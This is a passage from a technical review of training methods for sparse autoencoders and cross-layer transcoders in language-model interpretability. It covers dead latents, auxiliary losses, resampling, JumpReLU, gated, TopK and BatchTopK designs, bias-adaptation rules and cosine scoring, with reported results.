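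| Function | Value at u = −2 | Slope at u = −2 | Value at u = 1 | Slope at u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | 0.14 | 0.14 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| None (raw pre-activation) | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | −0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) tested the last two methods on a model that handles both images and text. With raw pre-activations, the auxiliary reconstruction was 7–14 times as large as the residual, and the extra term dominated the loss. Many moderate values can add up to a reconstruction this large. For example, if 512 latents each have the value −2 and unrelated decoder directions of length 1, their contributions sum to a vector of length about 45. The leaky ReLU avoided the overshoot and gave the same latents nonzero gradients, so they can learn again, though this doesn't establish that they become useful.

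Negative values can also keep a latent dead. A latent with value z and decoder direction d adds z·d to the auxiliary reconstruction. If z is negative, gradient descent turns d away from the remaining error, because z·d then points toward it. Once d points away, making z more negative reduces the error further, so the latent can help fit the residual while staying dead in the main model. If d starts out pointing toward the remaining error, the gradient raises z and may revive the latent. The leaky ReLU has the same problem on a smaller scale, but the exponential avoids it because its values are always positive.

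*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) adapts AuxK to cross-layer transcoders. These models resemble SAEs but reconstruct the output of each MLP block in a language model from the inputs to that block and earlier ones, so each latent can contribute to several layers. The auxiliary term ranks dead latents by the positive parts of their pre-activations, scaled by the length of their decoder weights, and then uses the raw pre-activations of those it selects. Dead latents with negative pre-activations all score zero, so they enter the term only on tokens where fewer than 360 dead latents have positive pre-activations. The problems with negative values should therefore arise less often.

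Zhuo and colleagues trained transcoders for Qwen3-8B with 32,768 latents at each of 36 layers. With AuxK at the usual weight of 1/32, 3.0–3.2% of latents were dead in the three TopK variants, compared with 41.2% in a JumpReLU model. The JumpReLU model also had a sparsity penalty and a different auxiliary loss, which Anthropic published in 2025, so this difference does not measure the effect of AuxK. They found that many latents died in the JumpReLU model if the penalty reduced the number of active latents too quickly. The TopK models started with 3,600 active latents per token and reduced the number to 360 over the first quarter of training, which may also have kept latents alive.

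### Reconstruction and interpretability after revival

Studies of these methods usually score the dictionary as a whole rather than scoring revived latents separately, so the evidence about revived latents is mostly indirect.

Reconstruction often improves when fewer latents are dead. Gao and colleagues saw this in their own SAEs, and *Size Doesn't Matter* reports similar results. Its modified encoder ranks latents by the cosine similarity between the input and their encoder weights. Without AuxK, this encoder reduced the share of dead latents on Gemma-2-2B from 54–69% to at most 0.1%, and the explained variance rose by 3.9 to 6.7%. Some of this gain may not come from the extra live latents, because the new ranking could have improved reconstruction in other ways. The opposite happened in one of the earlier tests by Wang and colleagues, where the SAE with far more dead latents reconstructed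 better than the one trained with AuxK.

Two encoders can have similar reconstruction and similar numbers of live latents but differ in what their latents represent. With AuxK, the standard and modified encoders in *Size Doesn't Matter* both had at least 99% live latents, and their explained variance differed by at most 0.4%. Yet the modified encoder was 14.6% better at sparse probing, a test of how well a few latents predict a known concept. Equalising the dead counts ruled out dead latents as the cause of this gap.

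Gao and colleagues also inspected the latents of their GPT-2 SAEs and judged most of them interpretable, even from randomly chosen activations. They found no separate ultralow-density peak. AuxK may have helped to prevent one, because it starts giving auxiliary gradients to any latent that fires less than about once in 10 million tokens. If most latents in a dictionary would have died without the countermeasures, and most are interpretable, then the countermeasures must have kept some of the interpretable ones alive. But Gao and colleagues formed their impression of interpretability from SAEs of several sizes, and measured the 90% death rate at only one.

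The JumpReLU transcoder of Zhuo and colleagues did well on a test of explanations despite having 41.2% dead latents. The test measures how much of a prompt's influence on the language model's next word passes only through latents and not through reconstruction errors. The JumpReLU transcoder scored 0.589, while the variant that chose its latents layer by layer scored 0.577 with only 3.0% dead. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the higher score to the JumpReLU transcoder's 452 active latents per token, compared with 360 in the other transcoder.

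### Recovery of rare features

Artificial data allows a more direct test because every true feature is known. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (October 2026), Vafaii, Rao and colleagues compared SAEs with 16,384 latents on *SynthSAEBench* data with the same number of true features. They also trained versions of three methods modified to keep more latents alive.

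The modified JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs used resampling every 2,500 steps during the first 80% of training, with new decoder directions taken from the residual. The modified BatchTopK SAE instead reserved a place in each batch for every latent's largest positive activation. This gives a gradient to any latent that is positive on at least one input in the batch, but not to the rest. The BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs also had an auxiliary loss with a weight of 1 for dead latents.

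The table shows the results before and after the changes. Direction match is the average similarity between the learned and true directions, and the last column gives the average F1 score for detecting the rarest quarter of features.

| Method | Main addition | Dead latents | Direction match | F1 for rare features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Reserved place for each latent | 1,672 → 504 | 0.54 → 0.81 | 0.30 → 0.59 |
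| JumpReLU | Resampling | 8,092 → 367 | 0.48 → 0.86 | 0.19 → 0.73 |
| Matryoshka | Resampling | 5,159 → 495 | 0.58 → 0.84 | 0.41 → 0.85 |

These are large improvements in the recovery of real features, so the changes did more than make latents fire. It is unclear how much resampling contributed, because the modified versions also lowered the learning rate toward the end of training and used different sparsity targets. The Matryoshka SAE, for example, went from 20 active latents per input to 35. The first number in each pair is an average of three runs, and the second comes from a single run.

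Resampling can also delete a latent that represents a rare feature. The Matryoshka SAE counted a latent as inactive after 100 steps without firing, or 102,400 inputs. A latent that fires on one input in 10,000 would almost never be silent for that long, but a latent that fires on one in 100,000 would be silent that long 36% of the time. Training included about 60 resets, so the rarer latent would very likely be resampled at least once. The high score for rare features suggests that this was not a serious problem on this data, but it could be in language models, where many latents fire less often.

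In Vafaii and colleagues' comparison of methods, the number of dead latents was a poor guide to recovery. An ordinary ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty had about 149 dead latents, fewer than any of the modified SAEs, but its F1 score for rare features was 0.52. The modified BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs had almost the same number of dead latents as each other, but scored 0.59 and 0.85. Vafaii and colleagues conclude that keeping latents active isn't enough for accurate recovery.

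A revived latent still learns slowly if its feature is rare. Vafaii and colleagues analysed how fast decoder directions approach their best values when the latents' activations stay fixed. Under plain gradient descent, if some latents fire a hundred times less often than others, the slowest part of the decoder takes at least a hundred times as long to learn as the fastest. In a simplified analysis of Adam, it still takes at least ten times as long.

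The paper's model, BeFOND, rescales the decoder updates to compensate for these differences. It has no encoder and computes each input's latents through repeated updates. It left at most one latent dead in each run and scored 0.95 on rare features, without resampling or an auxiliary loss.

### Revived latents in medical search

Bouchacourt and Brison tested whether having fewer dead latents improves performance on a practical task. Their SAEs turn medical questions and documents into sparse codes, and a search engine ranks the documents by how similar their codes are to the question's code. With 64 latents active per text, AuxK reduced the number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 on average, which is the drop described earlier. With 128 active, it reduced the number from 1,296 to 184.

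AuxK did not improve search results. On the training collection, results were about the same with and without it. In ten comparisons on other collections, Bouchacourt and Brison found no clear difference in seven and worse results with AuxK in three. The scores below measure how well the first ten results are ranked, out of 100.

| Collection | Active latents | Without AuxK | With AuxK |
|---|---|---|---|
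| Medical Sciences | 64 | 39.57 | 33.12 |
| NFCorpus | 128 | 35.19 | 33.08 |
| MIRIAD | 128 | 79.07 | 76.78 |

The averages come from three runs per setting, and the runs varied considerably. In separate tests without AuxK, sparse codes from the smallest dictionaries did at least as well as those from larger ones. Reviving thousands of latents has a similar effect to enlarging the dictionary, so it may have fitted the SAE more closely to the training collection without adding features useful elsewhere.

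## Methods that change the bias, threshold or activation function

An alternative to reviving dead latents is to change the activation function or set the encoder bias without gradient descent. For example, a separate threshold can remove interference without the shrinkage that a negative bias causes.

### A cut-off that does not shift the output

In 2014, Konda and colleagues, who had traced negative biases to the two roles of a hidden unit, proposed replacing the bias with a threshold. Their unit outputs w·x if w·x is above a threshold θ and zero otherwise. They set θ to 1 for every unit, trained on reconstruction error alone, and removed the threshold at test time, which leaves a ReLU without a bias.

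Three designs from 2024 have nearly the same form but learn the cut-off. In the table, x is the input after the SAE subtracts any pre-encoder bias, and each latent outputs zero when its condition is not met.

| Design | Output | Condition for firing | What trains the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded unit | w·x | w·x > θ | Nothing, since θ stays at 1 |
| Gated SAE | ReLU(w_mag·x + b_mag) | w_gate·x + b_gate > 0 | An L1 penalty and a second reconstruction |
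| ProLU | w·x | w·x > 0 and w·x + b > 0 | A substitute gradient on inputs where the latent fires |
| JumpReLU | z = w·x + b | z > θ | An approximate gradient from inputs with z close to θ |

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues introduced the JumpReLU version in *Jumping Ahead* (2024). ProLU is a JumpReLU with no encoder bias and a threshold of −b. A gated latent is also a JumpReLU if its two weight vectors differ only in length. Rajamanoharan and colleagues built their gated SAEs this way to save parameters. With w_mag = eʳw_gate, the threshold is θ = b_mag − eʳb_gate.

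Suppose w·x is 0.5 or 1.0 when a latent's feature is present, and interference alone can raise it to 0.3. In the single-feature case described earlier, an L1 penalty with λ = 0.6 produces a bias of −0.3. JumpReLU SAEs instead use an L0 penalty, which is λ times the number of latents that fire. A latent that reconstructs its feature exactly removes z² of squared error by firing with activation z and adds λ to the penalty, so the best threshold is √λ, which is also 0.3 when λ = 0.09.

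| w·x | ReLU, bias 0 | ReLU, bias −0.3 | JumpReLU, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (interference) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The biased ReLU and the JumpReLU both remove the interference, but the biased ReLU also subtracts 0.3 from each true reading, removing 60% of the weaker one. The JumpReLU's output is discontinuous, however, jumping from 0 to 0.3 as the reading rises past 0.3.

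### How the cut-off learns and how latents still die

Moving a threshold slightly changes the output only for inputs that lie exactly on it, so the ordinary gradient for θ is zero. The average loss over all inputs does change smoothly, however. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived its slope:

∂E[L]/∂θ = (E[2θ d·r | z = θ] − λ) p(θ)

Here d is the latent's decoder direction, r is the residual, and p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. The first term in the brackets is the reconstruction benefit that a higher threshold would lose, and λ is the penalty it would avoid. The estimate of this slope uses only inputs whose pre-activation lies in a narrow window of width ε around θ. Within the window, −θ/ε replaces the zero derivative of the latent's output, and −1/ε replaces the zero derivative of the count of active latents.

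If a latent's direction is useless, the expression in brackets is negative and gradient descent raises the threshold until no pre-activations are left near it. The latent is then silent, and its threshold, encoder weights and encoder bias all have zero gradient. The L0 penalty never gives the encoder bias a gradient, so it cannot push the bias down, but a rising threshold can kill a latent just as a falling bias can.

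Few latents died in the main experiments in *Jumping Ahead*, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues used neither resampling nor an auxiliary loss. They used 131,000 latents and 8 billion tokens of activations from Gemma 2 9B, and counted a latent as dead if it fired on fewer than one token in 10 million. Dead latents were a much bigger problem when Simon and colleagues used JumpReLU in an uncentred image SAE and when Zhuo and colleagues used it in a transcoder, so JumpReLU alone does not keep latents alive.

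The gate in a gated SAE is a step function, so the main reconstruction error gives the gate bias no gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues add two terms to the loss:

λ Σ ReLU(π_gate) + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π_gate))‖²

where π_gate contains the gate pre-activations and x̂_frozen is a copy of the decoder that these terms do not train. Together they are the ordinary loss of a ReLU SAE. The gate bias therefore follows the bias gradient derived earlier, and the L1 penalty still pushes it down. The shrinkage affects the gate pre-activations, which only decide whether the latent fires. In trained models, the gated reconstructions had almost the correct length, while those of ReLU SAEs were too short.

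A gate that is closed on every input gets no gradient from any term in the loss, so gated latents can die just as ReLU latents can. Gated SAEs trained with the original loss needed resampling, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that this became unnecessary once they multiplied each activation in the L1 penalty by the length of its decoder column.

ProLU has two versions, which use different substitute gradients for b. One uses the gradient b would have if it were added to the output, as in a ReLU, and the other multiplies that gradient by w·x. Both are zero when the latent is silent, so neither can revive it. ProLU also keeps the L1 penalty, which can still shrink activations through the weights.

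In the model of Konda and colleagues, a unit whose w·x never exceeds 1 gets no gradient either. Removing the threshold at test time would make such a unit fire on any input with a positive w·x, even though its weights had learned nothing. The paper gives no count of such units. It reports classification accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the best network built from thresholded units reached 64.1% and one built from a contractive autoencoder reached 63.9%.

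### Selection by rank

TopK keeps only the k latents with the largest pre-activations, so the encoder bias does not have to set the cut-off. It also needs no sparsity penalty, so an L1 term no longer pushes on the bias. When Gao and colleagues removed the encoder biases from a TopK SAE, training was slightly slower but the final error did not change. They note that such a model is a JumpReLU SAE whose threshold changes with each input so that exactly k latents fire.

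The TopK cut-off for each latent depends on the other latents. If k is 2 and three latents have pre-activations of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.4, the third outputs zero even though its pre-activation is far above zero. A latent that ranks below the top k on every input is dead-by-TopK.

TopK also makes k latents fire on inputs that need fewer. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) apply the limit to a whole batch instead of to each input. For a batch of n inputs, the model keeps the n × k largest activations, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. In one trained model, some inputs activated a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the inputs with very few active latents were start-of-text markers, which contain little information.

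A trained SAE should give the same result for an input whatever else is in the batch, so at test time Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch-wide ranking with a JumpReLU that has one threshold for all latents. They set this threshold by taking the smallest positive activation that survives selection in each of several batches and averaging these values. A latent selected only in batches with an unusually low cut-off could fire during training and still be dead at test time.

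BatchTopK ranks latent activations across all inputs in a batch, so a latent can still die if its activations never rank high enough to be kept. Bussmann and colleagues kept AuxK in their training for this reason.

### Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose

Tied initialisation, which starts each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, helps keep latents alive by slowing the fall of their biases. Suppose one latent fires alone, with a decoder direction d of length 1 and an average activation of 1. If its encoder weights also equal d, its activation is the amount of d in the input, so ρ_j is zero and the bias gradient is P_jλ. If the decoder direction is unrelated to the encoder weights, the latent's entire output is error and the gradient is P_j(λ + 2). With λ = 0.2, plain gradient descent lowers the bias 11 times as fast in the second case. When many latents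 fire together, their combined output can be too large even with tied initialisation, so the initial weights should also be small.

In April 2024, Anthropic described a training recipe for ReLU SAEs that used tied initialisation with zero biases. It let the decoder columns have any length and changed the sparsity penalty to

λ Σ fᵢ‖W_d,i‖

where fᵢ is the activation of latent i and W_d,i is its decoder column. The model therefore cannot lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder columns. The penalty started at zero and reached full strength after 5% of training, which gives latents some time to find useful directions first.

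Fewer than 1% of latents were dead on 10 million samples, without resampling or ghost gradients. Anthropic considered the change to the decoder lengths and the penalty the most important, but it had not tested every change separately, so the result does not show how much tied initialisation contributed. The counts reported by Templeton and colleagues suggest that the figure may not hold for larger dictionaries.

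### Choosing the firing rate at the start

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe uses JumpReLU latents with thresholds exp(tᵢ), which are always positive. Before training, it uses a sample of the data to set each encoder bias so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs, where m is the number of latents. With a million latents, this fraction is 1%. About 10,000 latents therefore fire on each input at the start of training, whatever the dictionary's size.

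If q_j is the value that w_j·x exceeds on the chosen fraction of inputs, the bias has to be

b_j = exp(t_j) − q_j

This cancels any constant shift from the activation mean, as centring does. In the earlier example with a signal of standard deviation 1, if we ignore the threshold, a latent with a shift of −32 would start with a bias of about +30, and one with a shift of +32 would start with a bias of about −34. Both would fire on 1% of inputs. During training, however, changes to the encoder weights can bring the shift back.

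For an SAE, the recipe also initializes the encoder to (n/m) times the decoder's transpose, where n is the number of input dimensions. In the April recipe, the initial reconstruction error grew with dictionary size. The n/m factor makes each latent's initial output smaller in wider dictionaries.

The loss for an input x is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ_S Σ tanh(c fᵢ‖W_d,i‖) + λ_P Σ ReLU(exp(tᵢ) − fᵢ)‖W_d,i‖

The tanh levels off, so the sparsity penalty hardly affects strong activations. With c = 4 and decoder columns of length 1, the penalty pushes down an activation of 0.1 about 640 times as hard as an activation of 1. Anthropic raises λ_S from zero throughout training.

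The last term is the pre-activation loss, which is meant to train latents whenever they are inactive. As printed, it contains the activation fᵢ, which is zero for an inactive latent. Its gradient would then lower the threshold and shorten the decoder column but would not update the encoder. Since the threshold cannot fall below zero, this could not revive a latent whose pre-activations are always negative. The name of the loss suggests that fᵢ should be the pre-activation uᵢ.

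With uᵢ in the formula, the loss raises the encoder bias at a constant rate on every input where the latent is silent, however negative its pre-activation. Dead-by-ReLU latents therefore get a gradient, unlike with AuxK with an inner ReLU. The weight λ_P is only 3 × 10⁻⁶, but Adam largely cancels this factor when a latent has no other gradient. At the suggested learning rate of 0.0002, the bias could take about 5,000 steps to rise by 1.

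This gradient makes a latent fire more often, regardless of what the reconstruction is missing. It also adds a multiple of the average input to the latent's encoder weights. If the activation mean is large, a latent could revive by aligning with the mean and learn a feature only later, or never.

Anthropic called the loss extremely helpful against dead latents and thought the bias initialisation was important too. It did not publish counts of dead latents with and without them, and said it had not tested all its choices extensively.

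### Group Bias Adaptation

The January recipe sets firing rates only at the start. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, by Chen and colleagues, introduces Group Bias Adaptation, which keeps controlling them during training. It trains every parameter except the encoder biases by gradient descent on reconstruction error, and changes those biases by a separate rule.

The method divides the latents into equal groups and gives group k a target frequency p_k. The default is ten groups with targets that fall in equal ratios from 10% to 0.1%, so that some latents suit common features and others suit rare ones. Every input has length 1. After every 50 training steps, the algorithm does the following:

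1. For each latent j, compute the fraction of recent inputs on which it fired, p̂_j, and its largest pre-activation, r_j, counted as zero if negative.
2. For each group, average r_j over the latents that fired, to get r̄_k.
3. If p̂_j is above p_k, change the bias to max(b_j − γ₋r_j, −1).
4. If p̂_j is below one in a million, change the bias to min(b_j + γ₊r̄_k, 0).

The constants γ₋ and γ₊ are small step sizes. If both are 0.01, a latent that fires too often and has a largest pre-activation of 0.8 has its bias lowered from −0.1 to −0.108. A dead latent in a group where r̄_k is 0.6 has its bias raised from −0.5 to −0.494. That bias would reach zero after 84 updates, or 4,200 training steps, if the latent did not fire before then.

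The target acts as a maximum firing rate. A latent in the 1% group that fires on one input in 10,000 keeps its bias, because it is below the target but not inactive. The limit of −1 lets a few latents fire more often than their target if their features are very common.

The rule cannot revive every latent because it cannot raise a bias above zero. If w_j·(x − b_pre) is negative on all inputs, the latent stays dead even with a bias of zero. A large activation mean could cause this.

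### The recovery theorem

Chen and colleagues proved that a simplified version of the method finds every true feature. The theorem assumes the following about the data:

- Each input is a sum of a small, fixed number of features with non-negative strengths.
- The feature directions are random vectors with normally distributed entries.
- Any two features seldom occur together.
- All features are about equally frequent and are often strong enough to detect.

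The SAE has a smooth version of the ReLU, tied encoder and decoder weights, and outputs so small that the latents do not affect one another. With high probability, after a constant number of training steps, each feature has its own latent that points in almost exactly the same direction.

The dictionary has to be very wide. Leaving out small corrections, the number of latents M must satisfy

M ≥ n exp(b²/2h²)

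where n is now the number of features, b is the bias, and h is the strength that a feature reaches in a reasonable share of the inputs that contain it. The bias must also give a suitable firing rate. If a feature occurs on a fraction f of inputs, the rate should be above f and below roughly √f. A target of 0.1% therefore suits features that occur on between one in a million and one in a thousand inputs.

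For a firing rate of 1%, b is −2.33. If each input contains three equally strong features, h² is 1/3 and the theorem requires more than 3,000 latents per feature. In experiments on artificial data with 384 features, Chen and colleagues needed fewer than three per feature. They attribute the difference to interactions that the theorem leaves out. Once a latent has learned a feature, the feature disappears from the residual, so other latents do not learn it again.

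The theorem has little bearing on dead latents because it keeps the bias fixed. Fixing the bias is reasonable under the theorem's assumptions, since the pre-activations stay approximately normal and the firing rate hardly changes. Real activations may not behave this way, and the theorem does not cover the rule that raises the biases of inactive latents.

The experiments compared the full method, which uses several groups, with a single-group version on artificial data in which half of the features were rarer than the rest. The single-group version recovered far fewer of the rare features once they were less than 0.3 times as frequent as the others. The full method still recovered many of them at less than 0.1 times the frequency.

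Chen and colleagues also trained SAEs with about 66,000 latents on three layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. At the same sparsity, their method reconstructed about as well as TopK and better than an L1 penalty or a single group. Its latents were more consistent than TopK's across training runs with different random seeds, but L1's were more consistent still in three of four comparisons. These comparisons measure reconstruction, sparsity and consistency, not how much the bias rule reduced the number of dead latents.

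### Scoring latents by direction

An ordinary pre-activation grows with the length of the input. Under BatchTopK, inputs with long activation vectors can therefore take most of the places in a batch, and latents that respond to other inputs may never win one. *Size Doesn't Matter* replaces the pre-activation with

sᵢ = eᵇ‖x‖ᵃ cos(x, wᵢ) + b_enc,i

where x is the centred input and a and b are learned. With a = 1 this is an ordinary pre-activation with encoder weights of fixed length, and with a = 0 only the direction of the input matters. In the recommended version, each latent has its own b and its own a, which is the sum of a shared value and a small individual correction.

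The 2026 test on Qwen3-8B without an auxiliary loss gave these results:

| Layer | Dead, ordinary score | Dead, cosine score | Gain in explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% | 3.5% |
| 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% | 1.6% |
| 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% | 7.6% |

A simpler version with one value of a for all latents did about as well at layers 9 and 27, but at layer 18 it left 85.3% of latents dead, more than the ordinary score did. The better version still left over a quarter of the latents dead at every layer, so cosine scoring does not replace an auxiliary loss on this model.

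Another experiment used AuxK and 80 active latents per input to separate the effect of input length from that of encoder weight length. It compared per-input TopK with AbsTopK, which ranks latents by absolute value. Ignoring biases, the input's length multiplies the scores of all latents ranked within that input equally, but latents with longer encoder weights still have an advantage. The last column gives the accuracy of the best single latent at predicting a known concept.

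| Selection rule | Score | Dead latents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Ordinary | 91.7% | 0.731 |
| TopK | Encoder weights of length 1 | 80.5% | 0.645 |
| TopK | Cosine | 6.1% | 0.802 |
| AbsTopK | Ordinary | 92.4% | 0.690 |
| AbsTopK | Encoder weights of length 1 | 0.0% | 0.668 |
| AbsTopK | Cosine | 6.2% | 0.827 |

*Size Doesn't Matter* attributes the dead latents to unequal weight lengths. This explanation fits the AbsTopK results. Under TopK, however, most latents still died when all weights had the same length, so something else must have contributed. Fixing the weight length lowered accuracy under both rules, even though more latents were alive.

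Cosine scoring can kill most latents if it is set up badly. Without the learned scale, scores are at most about 1, far too small to reconstruct activations with lengths in the hundreds, and 97% of latents died. When each latent had a completely separate a, 83.4% died at layer 27, most of them within 500 training steps. On Mistral-7B, whose early activations are short, the default initial scale was about ten times too large and killed every latent in one layer. Setting b's initial value from the average activation length fixed this.

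### Reconstruction, sparsity and extra settings

| Method | Reconstruction at equal sparsity | Control of sparsity | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated SAE | Better than ReLU with L1 | Indirect, through λ | Up to 50% more computation per training step |
| JumpReLU | At least as good as gated and TopK on Gemma 2 9B | Indirect, through λ | Window width and starting threshold |
| TopK | Similar to gated | Exact for each input | Partial sorting, usually AuxK |
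| BatchTopK | Better than TopK | Exact on average | Sorting a batch, AuxK and a test-time threshold |
| January 2025 recipe | No separate comparison | Indirect, through λ_S | Several constants and a sample of data for the biases |
| Group Bias Adaptation | Similar to TopK | Through target frequencies | Groups, targets and bias step sizes |
| Cosine score | Equal to BatchTopK when both use AuxK | Same as the selection rule | 8–10% more training time |

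Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated SAEs with ReLU SAEs that had 50% more latents, to account for the extra compute that gated SAEs need in training. The gated SAEs still needed only about half as many active latents for a similar reconstruction. Gating increases total training time by less than 50%, because much of that time usually goes into producing the language model's activations.

Whether JumpReLU or BatchTopK performs better depends on the test. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. But when they put the reconstructions back into Gemma, BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions better than JumpReLU did only at the sparsest setting, k = 16.

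JumpReLU's sparsity is also harder to set. *Size Doesn't Matter* reports failed attempts to train JumpReLU SAEs with 80 active latents per input on 50 million tokens. The number of active latents rose into the thousands within a few hundred steps, even when the penalty varied more than 30-fold. Longer training might have fixed this. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also offer a penalty that targets a chosen number of active latents directly:

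λ(‖f‖₀/L₀ − 1)²

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents and L₀ is the target.

Methods that reduce shrinkage can produce more latents that fire very often. When Anthropic compared SAEs with 37 or 38 active latents per token, 4,998 latents in the gated SAE fired on more than one token in 1,000, compared with 360 in the ReLU SAE. In a TopK SAE with k = 100, dozens of latents fired on more than a tenth of all tokens, and most of these had no clear meaning. Anthropic recommended lower values of k to avoid the meaningless ones. In blind ratings of 100 latents from several SAEs, it found no clear difference in interpretability between the methods.
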